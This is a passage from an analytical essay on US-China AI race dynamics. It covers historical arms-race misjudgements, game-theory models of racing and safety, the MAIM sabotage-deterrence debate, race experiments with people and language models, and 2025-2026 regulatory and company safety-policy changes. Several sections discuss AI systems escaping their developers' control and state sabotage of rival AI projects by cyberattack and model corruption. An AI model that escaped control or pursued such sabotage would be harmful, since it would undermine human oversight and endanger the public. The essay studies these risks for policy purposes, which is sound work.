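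By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and narrowly won the presidency. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), the scare set patterns that lasted through the whole Cold War. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning the truth. Belfield estimates that the scare brought the build-up forward by about five years. American intelligence had already made a similar mistake in the mid-1950s, when it expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the United States built up a fleet of over 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93.

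The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, presents the engineer Missy Cummings's argument that AI carries the same danger. Advances in AI are relatively easy to fake, so one country's bluff could lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work. For now, though, leading Chinese developers mostly say they are behind.

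A bigger difference from 1960 is that Kennedy said the United States was behind, while Trump says it is "well ahead", according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned of a "compute gap" in 2024, and Lovely noticed the echo of the "missile gap", but chip counts show a gap of about seven to one in America's favour. Americans now know more about their rival's hardware than they did about Soviet missiles. They are more likely to be wrong about what China is trying to do, which satellites do little to reveal.

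### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers. Earlier computers mostly did arithmetic, but these were meant to draw logical conclusions from stored facts, using many processors at once, and eventually to translate languages, hold conversations and give expert advice. Japanese companies had just taken much of the memory-chip market from American companies, so the project alarmed people. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

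Competing American computer companies responded quickly by setting up a joint research company, MCC, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to make such ventures legally safer. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars in ten years, roughly twice what the Japanese government spent on the Fifth Generation. Its projects included a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. DARPA's managers had wanted a large AI programme anyway, and the Japanese threat helped them persuade Congress to fund it.

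This time the rival's project was real, and its engineers built fast parallel machines for logic. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that specialised ones had little advantage, and rules of logic turned out to be a poor way to handle language or vision. Doubts grew through the late 1980s. When the ten-year project ended in 1992, Japan had no commercial product from it and offered the software free to anyone.

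The American reaction did far less harm than the two nuclear sprints, and some of the money paid for useful research on chips and parallel computing. Americans also made a different kind of mistake, because they were right that Japan was racing but wrong to think its approach would succeed. A government plan with a target date is weak evidence of future capability, and that includes China's 2017 plan, with its brain-inspired chips and swarms. The same is true of a Manhattan Project for AGI. If Congress had funded one in 2017, officials might well have backed the wrong methods.

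### What a few cases can support

People who warn against racing chose these three stories because all of them are about overestimating a rival. The Soviet atomic bomb is the obvious example of underestimating one. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet test was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight weeks after that estimate, on 29 August 1949.

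Wohlstetter (1974) compared the forecasts that American defence secretaries gave Congress with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that after the brief missile gap, Americans regularly underestimated how many offensive weapons the Soviet Union would have, while the belief spread that they always overestimated. Wohlstetter had been one of the RAND strategists who warned in the 1950s of a Soviet surprise attack, so he had a reputation to defend. But he checked published forecasts against later counts, which is better evidence than a few memorable stories.

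A reader put much the same objection to Belfield, who accepted it. He said he had not tried to find out whether countries more often sprint by mistake or mistakenly fail to sprint, and would like someone to. His examples show that brilliant, well-informed people can be wrong about being in a race, with serious consequences. But the examples alone give no good reason to put the chance that Americans are wrong about China at 20 percent rather than 80.

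The bomb project and the missile build-up are more useful as examples of how programmes continue after the fears that justified them have gone. By then both had budgets, staff and supporters, which kept them going. Secrecy also helped the errors persist, by keeping Rotblat quiet and restricting the 1961 missile estimate to a few officials. Anyone who proposes a national AGI programme should therefore say in advance what evidence about China would justify ending it, which the Commission did not do in its 2024 recommendation.

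In one of Belfield's shorter examples, the Soviet Union misjudged the United States. President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Today, by contrast, the American president says that the winner of the AI race wins everything, and Chinese officials have better documentary evidence of an American race for superintelligence than Americans have of a Chinese one.

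## Game theory and simulated races

A government that believes it is in a race has to decide how cautious it can be without falling behind. Game theorists study that decision by specifying what each side wants and can do, then looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no side would change on its own if it knew the others' choices. It is realistic for a model to assume that governments believe they are in a race, because American and Chinese officials both have reasons to suspect that the other country is racing, whether or not it is.

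### A race between two teams

Most later work builds on a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

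A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). The paper gives the result without all the steps, but they are short. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower can expect (1 − e)s. If the follower wins instead with some lower safety level, it can expect exactly that level, because its own success is worth 1. The follower will therefore cut its safety as far as (1 − e)s to win, but no further. At that point its score is c − D − (1 − e)s, where c is the leader's capability, and the leader's score is c − s. The leader stays ahead if

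c − s ≥ c − D − (1 − e)s

which simplifies to

s ≤ D/e

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing, which is D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e. A decade later, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager derived the same level for the leader and (1 − e)D/e for the follower in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 because the follower would give up every precaution to win, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At e = 0.5, the follower will go no lower than 0.3, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. Doubling the lead instead of halving the enmity would reduce the risk by the same amount.

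The follower never wins this simulated race and can only make the leader's victory more dangerous. This result should be uncomfortable for anyone worried about China reaching advanced AI first, because the harm comes from how the leader responds to the threat of being overtaken.

In the model, a lead of 1 equals the time that complete safety would add to the leader's work. A four-month lead is therefore about 0.33 if that delay is one year, and about 0.08 if it is four years. Nobody knows the real delay, so the model can't be used to convert the measured lag between American and Chinese AI systems into a chance of disaster. It does show why nobody can call that lag comfortable or dangerous without first estimating the delay.

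### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

In the first and simplest case, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and if it wins it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

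| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would make a difference. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

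Full knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with full knowledge and 78 percent with private knowledge. Extra teams usually add danger, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is very large, because the race is then likely to include at least one strong and careful team.

Armstrong and colleagues' model is not enough reason for the United States and China to hide their progress from each other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The teams in their model also choose a safety level once and cannot react afterwards, whereas later models let them.

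### When luck matters

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a lottery in which a better score only improves the odds. If the two teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A team with a score advantage of 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time at m = 1 and 95 percent at m = 10. As m approaches infinity, this model approaches the original one.

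More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a state gives up improves its chances of winning by more. Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In one example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it is more dangerous only when m is above 6. When capabilities are public, some states learn that they are too far apart to bother competing, and others learn that they are nearly level. In less decisive races, where m is lower, the first effect outweighs the second.

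AI research involves a lot of luck when it depends on new ideas, but it may be quite predictable when it depends mainly on scaling up a known method. A contest to spend the most on chips could therefore be easier to forecast and more tempting to cheat in.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real race, the loser tests dangerous systems too. Suppose the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows their own capability. Each state then chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would have chosen under the earlier assumption, at least where that was less than complete safety. This is because precautions slow a state down, while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

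They illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles should have discouraged the Americans if everyone could verify them. Since nobody could, the United States hurried, like a state that privately believes it is weak. This reading is plausible, but a handful of chosen cases can't test the model.

### When a lead makes the follower reckless

In the models so far, a larger lead that everyone can see makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found conditions under which such a lead makes the race more dangerous.

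In the model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe, so the states have a reason to wait. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

A follower at the first level can only deploy technology it barely understands. In one of Stafford and colleagues' worked cases, each attempt carries an 11 percent chance of disaster. If the follower reaches the second level, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 percent chance of disaster. What it does in the meantime depends on how much it would hate to lose and whether its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning.

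If the follower could accept losing, or has almost no chance of winning, it waits. A large lead is then safe, and the danger rises when the follower catches up, because both states then have a reason to deploy early. But a follower that dreads losing and has a real chance of winning will gamble on the 11 percent. The leader may respond by deploying a riskier version itself, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. In that case, the world becomes safer if the follower catches up.

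The original model leaves this out because a follower in that model can't overtake a leader who knows its capability. If luck also affects who wins, the most dangerous follower is one that is both capable and desperate.

China's developers are months behind and clearly capable, so they fit half of this description. Whether they fit the other half depends on how Beijing would regard an American victory. In this model, export controls that push China from slightly behind to hopelessly behind would reduce the danger, but controls that push it from level to slightly behind could increase it. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to decide which great power to help. They would rather reduce the enmity between the powers, a step that never makes things worse in their model.

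They also found that safety research can backfire. With enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent the follower holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 would therefore lead both states to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. Larger improvements still help, as do small ones when both states would have deployed the technology anyway.

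*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the follower gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, the size of the gap between the two determines whether the bargain can prevent a race.

### Races in which each side can respond

Real developers can slow down, watch what their rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and not before, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

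Suppose that racing at full speed would raise two firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and that safety research moves at half that speed. If the firms slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 10 percentage points less each year. Slowing down together would leave them better off only if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10 percent a year. When the risk is low enough, only racing is an equilibrium, and when it is high, only lasting restraint is. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

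Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The earlier finding that ignorance is safe applies when each side chooses only once, since knowing that a rival is close then only adds temptation. When the sides can respond to each other, each side's restraint depends on seeing the other's. A contest that lasts years is closer to this second situation, so the case for openness is stronger than the 2013 table suggests. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that would stop if their rivals did. When they can't monitor each other well, stopping becomes a war of attrition.

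A leader can also stop for longer than its lead without being overtaken. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for the case where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. If u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, catching up takes

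(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

times as long as the original lead. Without any copying, a leader six months ahead can stop for six months. If copying supplies half of the follower's progress, u is 1 and the leader can stop for just over eight months. If it supplies four-fifths, u is 4 and the leader can stop for 12.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an input and worked backwards from it to the large share of copying. Nobody has measured that share, but DeepSeek's researchers expect to fall further behind without distillation, which suggests that the share is substantial.

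In the same model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for a year, and 27 percent if both pause for a year. But a mutual pause can last longer, and a two-year one lowers the chance to 7 percent. All of these figures assume that the first country to finish somehow also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of a catastrophe after a two-year mutual pause rises from 7 percent to 79 percent.

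Companies inside one country have much the same problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three competing laboratories that go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent again come from the AI Futures Project, so the paper estimates how much the common rule would change the outcome, but not the risk of racing itself.

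According to Gan, competition would disappear if every laboratory immediately published everything it discovered. In *Racing to the Precipice*, equally capable teams take no precautions at all, because they can still get ahead by being reckless. A laboratory would gain nothing from recklessness if all discoveries were shared at once. China's open-weight models fall well short of this, since they are released after a delay and without all the research behind them.

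Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that having more competitors also increases the danger when they share a fixed pool of resources, because more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. In a large enough market, firms race even though they would be better off if nobody built AGI. Merging laboratories into a national project might therefore reduce the danger within a country, although the other country could see it as the start of a sprint.

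### Is racing self-defeating?

In Gan's two-country model, each country can pause or advance. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other country does, each does better by advancing, so both advance and get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. The numbers come from valuing survival at 1 and control of the world's most powerful technology at 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. A country that advances alone can therefore expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2. (Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published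 by RAND, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of such interactions, on the analogy of nuclear strategy.)

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who favour racing generally assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, a rival that saw itself losing would have a strong motive to attack before the leader finished. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the AI. And if the American government won and kept control of the AI, it would hold power that its own courts and voters might be unable to check.

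*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would draw time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control because falling behind seemed worse. This would correspond to a value of e close to 1 in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*.

One objection is that even a bad race may be better than losing one, since the worst result in the table is to pause while the other country advances. Katzke and Futerman answer that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too.

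In Gan's model, a modest increase in risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If a country advancing alone ran a 35 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20, its expected payoff would be 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. Neither country would then want to break a pause that the other was keeping, though each would still advance if it expected the other to. So a good part of the dispute is about how dangerous a government thinks its own project is. Officials will see a prisoner's dilemma if they are confident that their engineers can control superintelligence, and a trust dilemma if they doubt it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, the loser of a safe race keeps part of the prize, and the larger that part is, the less reason a country has to gamble.

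The argument about war works only if the rival also believes in a decisive advantage, and there is little sign that Beijing does. If it doesn't, it has less reason to attack, but the United States also loses its best excuse for hurrying, which was that China would otherwise get there first. An American could still consistently want the advantage for its own sake, but that is a case for dominance rather than self-defence. China's leaders could also change their minds about superintelligence as the United States got closer to it.

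### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the danger of attack could create stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), respectively an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state can foresee this, none would make the bid.

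In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe how the sabotage might escalate. A state might begin with cyberattacks, then corrupt the rival's models, and finally destroy data centres or the chip supply chain. The threat alone might make countries police themselves. They compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences because they might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

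This gives a state that is behind a way to avoid losing without catching up. China couldn't use it to reach advanced AI first, but might be able to use it to stop the United States from doing so.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the timing differs. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before its rival's AI project is finished, while the evidence is still ambiguous. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists what MAIM lacks compared with nuclear deterrence, including clear red lines, good visibility and confidence about who carried out an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage may not be able to stop a project, in which case the threat isn't credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is for countries to observe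 each other's progress.

A rival's research advances are harder to observe than its data centres. Satellites can show cooling fans turning at Huawei's Horinger campus, but they can't show that a laboratory has found a better algorithm or automated its own research. Destroying a data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and it would leave the researchers alive and probably a copy of the model somewhere else.

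The threat of sabotage can deter a state even if the sabotage might fail, though. If successful sabotage put both countries back into an open race, then with Gan's payoffs a 32 percent chance of success would be enough to deter a breakout. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to be 54 percent. The more a state values superintelligence, the more likely sabotage must be to succeed, and MAIM is meant for a world in which states think superintelligence is worth almost everything.

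In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer their critics by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so states are likely to threaten sabotage with or without a theory of deterrence. They think the useful question is how to make those threats less likely to escalate. This is the strongest part of their case, and most of the objections about red lines don't undermine it. It supports better communication between the two governments more than it supports confidence that deterrence will hold.

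Wildeford complains that it is unclear whether MAIM describes the world or recommends a policy. As a description, it is hard to square with the American government's open declaration that it wants AI dominance, since a state that feared sabotage would presumably be more discreet. Defenders can say that today's models are still too weak to provoke anyone. That may be true, but it would also mean that the theory has not yet been tested.

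### People playing the race

Real people may not play the way these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

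A winner who had played Unsafe could lose the whole payoff in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 90 percent group, a winner who always played Unsafe would lose the payoff nine times out of ten.

Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players imitated their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were nearly twice as high after an opponent had done so.

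The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just played Safe against a Safe opponent, each step ahead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of playing Unsafe. The experiment is decent evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

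The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that makes an AI race alarming, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the follower holds back partly because a disaster would hit it too. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin the other player, or less careful if they bore only part of the damage. An experiment in which a disaster hurt both players could show which is true, and would test the formal models much more directly.

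*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's and varied less. Researchers who use AI players as a cheap substitute for officials in a simulated crisis could therefore get a more dramatic race than people would produce.

Role-playing games are less controlled but more realistic. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known one about AI, teams act as governments and technology companies, choosing policies and research as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. Races were recurrent and destabilising. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these proved fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could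 change the course of a game.

In all 43 games, the designers decided in advance that powerful AI was possible, how it might arrive and what it could do, and the players knew the game was about its dangers. The share of games that ended in catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence of the real chance of one. RAND's exercises on advanced AI, in which participants act as senior American officials in a crisis, have the same limit.

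Such games are better at finding gaps in a plan. If a team signs an agreement and then discovers that it can't tell whether the other side is cheating, that lesson holds outside the game, however likely or unlikely the scenario is. Officials given an hour to decide whether to sabotage a foreign laboratory may also find that they don't know whom to call first.

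## How rivalry has changed national rules and company safety commitments

Most models of an AI race predict that developers will cut their precautions when a rival is close behind. Between January 2025 and December 2026, governments and companies rewrote their safety rules many times and often published their reasons. Those reasons may not be the real ones. A politician who dislikes regulation can cite China when repealing it, and a company that wants to release a product can cite China when weakening its own rules. American developers also have competitors in both China and San Francisco, and both groups give them the same motive to hurry.

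### Washington

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that xAI's Grok 3 would have crossed that threshold in early 2025, while DeepSeek's R1 used about a twenty-fifth of the threshold amount. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

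The new order criticizes "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI and doesn't name China. Republicans had already promised the repeal on similar grounds in their July 2024 platform. R1 caused what LawAI called "something of a panic" in the United States half a year later, so the panic can't explain the promise. The panic did lead people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask for tighter export controls, which slow China down without changing American safety rules.

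In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later tested DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attacked "censorship and regulations" when he announced the change. The centre's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Rivalry may have saved the institute by giving an administration hostile to regulation a reason to keep employing people who test models for dangerous abilities.

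Politicians invoked China more openly when they tried to override state AI laws. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, and supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would help China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order that "Ensures a National Policy Framework" for AI, according to the title of a fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project. The order described the United States as in a race with adversaries, directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. But the state law it singled out was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms and has little to do with who trains the next frontier model. Companies would also want one set of rules instead of fifty even without competition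 from China.

The clearest case of rivalry delaying a national measure came in May 2026. President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The order asked companies only for voluntary collaboration, and he signed a version of it in June without a ceremony.

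The rules then moved the other way on 29 September, when Trump had six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, likewise described the commitments as voluntary. At the same event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Accidents had forced the administration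 to act, and its views on competition probably help explain why it did so little.

It is less clear how far rivalry explains the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that an appeals court let this stand in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Rivalry was part of the background, since the Pentagon's AI strategy from that January treated military AI as a race in which moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using imperfect systems. But a defence ministry could resent a supplier's conditions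 even without a foreign rival, and domestic politics may have played a part, as Basu calls Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a "MAGA bogeyman". Rivalry also seems an incomplete explanation because the Pentagon was penalising one of the country's best developers.

### Three states that passed laws anyway

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

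These laws cover the same companies that Washington wants to win the race. If the pressure from China had been overwhelming, California, where most of them are based, would probably have been the last state to regulate them. The argument about China may matter less to governors and state legislators because they aren't responsible for national security. Party may also explain the laws, since Democrats run all three states. Nobody can tell these explanations apart until a Republican state passes a similar law or a Democratic president has to decide on a federal one.

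The laws are also easy to obey, since they mostly require a company to write down what it does, let someone check it and report what goes wrong. None of them makes a developer wait several months before training a larger model. Rivalry hasn't prevented disclosure rules, but we can't tell from these laws whether any American legislature would accept slower progress. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 10 million dollars to 1 million before the governor signed the law, after heavy lobbying by the industry.

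### China

China had binding rules on generative AI before the United States had any. A draft from April 2023 would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could have met. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempt systems that aren't offered to the public. Officials softened the draft within three months, while Chinese companies were trying to compete with ChatGPT. Rivalry with the United States is one possible reason, but the economy was also weak, and the companies had complained that the draft was unworkable.

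China's remaining rules are still stricter than anything in American federal law. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company tests the model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of them. Many of those questions are about politics. The Communist Party has its own reasons for controlling what chatbots say, so the survival of these rules is poor evidence that China has resisted competitive pressure to neglect the dangers that worry AI safety researchers.

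China has mostly issued guidance on those dangers. Version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, discusses people losing control of AI and the misuse of models to make weapons, but companies don't have to follow it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A general AI law was in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025. China has kept its rules on content and added labeling rules for AI-generated material, but like Washington it has avoided binding limits on frontier development.

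Moonshot chose to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's scores on hacking tests. As far as anyone has reported, no Chinese rule required the limit. The decision is a small counterexample to the idea that a developer that is behind will give up any precaution to catch up.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a model over the internet. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Rivalry is the most likely reason for the tightening, since the proposal resembles the American controls and came a month before Trump and President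 Xi met. But the draft restricts who may receive the technology and places no new requirements on the people building it, so it would not make a dangerous model any safer if the model stayed in China or its developer had already published it.

### What companies promised to do if a competitor didn't

Several American developers have written rivalry into their safety policies. When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) argues that its measures protect society only if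 other developers adopt similar ones.

From 2024, Anthropic reserved the right in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate if it did so.

Whether the added risk is small depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a competitor's system and Anthropic's each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the danger is a terrorist who needs only one capable model, and the competitor's is good enough, Anthropic's adds almost nothing. But if the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, the two chances are roughly independent, and the second system raises the total from 10 percent to 19 percent. The clause is reasonable for the first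 kind of danger but almost useless as a defence for the second, which Anthropic's leaders now write about most.

None of these policies mentions China in the clause, so "another developer" could be DeepSeek or a domestic competitor. A Chinese open-weight model might well trigger the clause, though, because its safeguards are so easy to remove.

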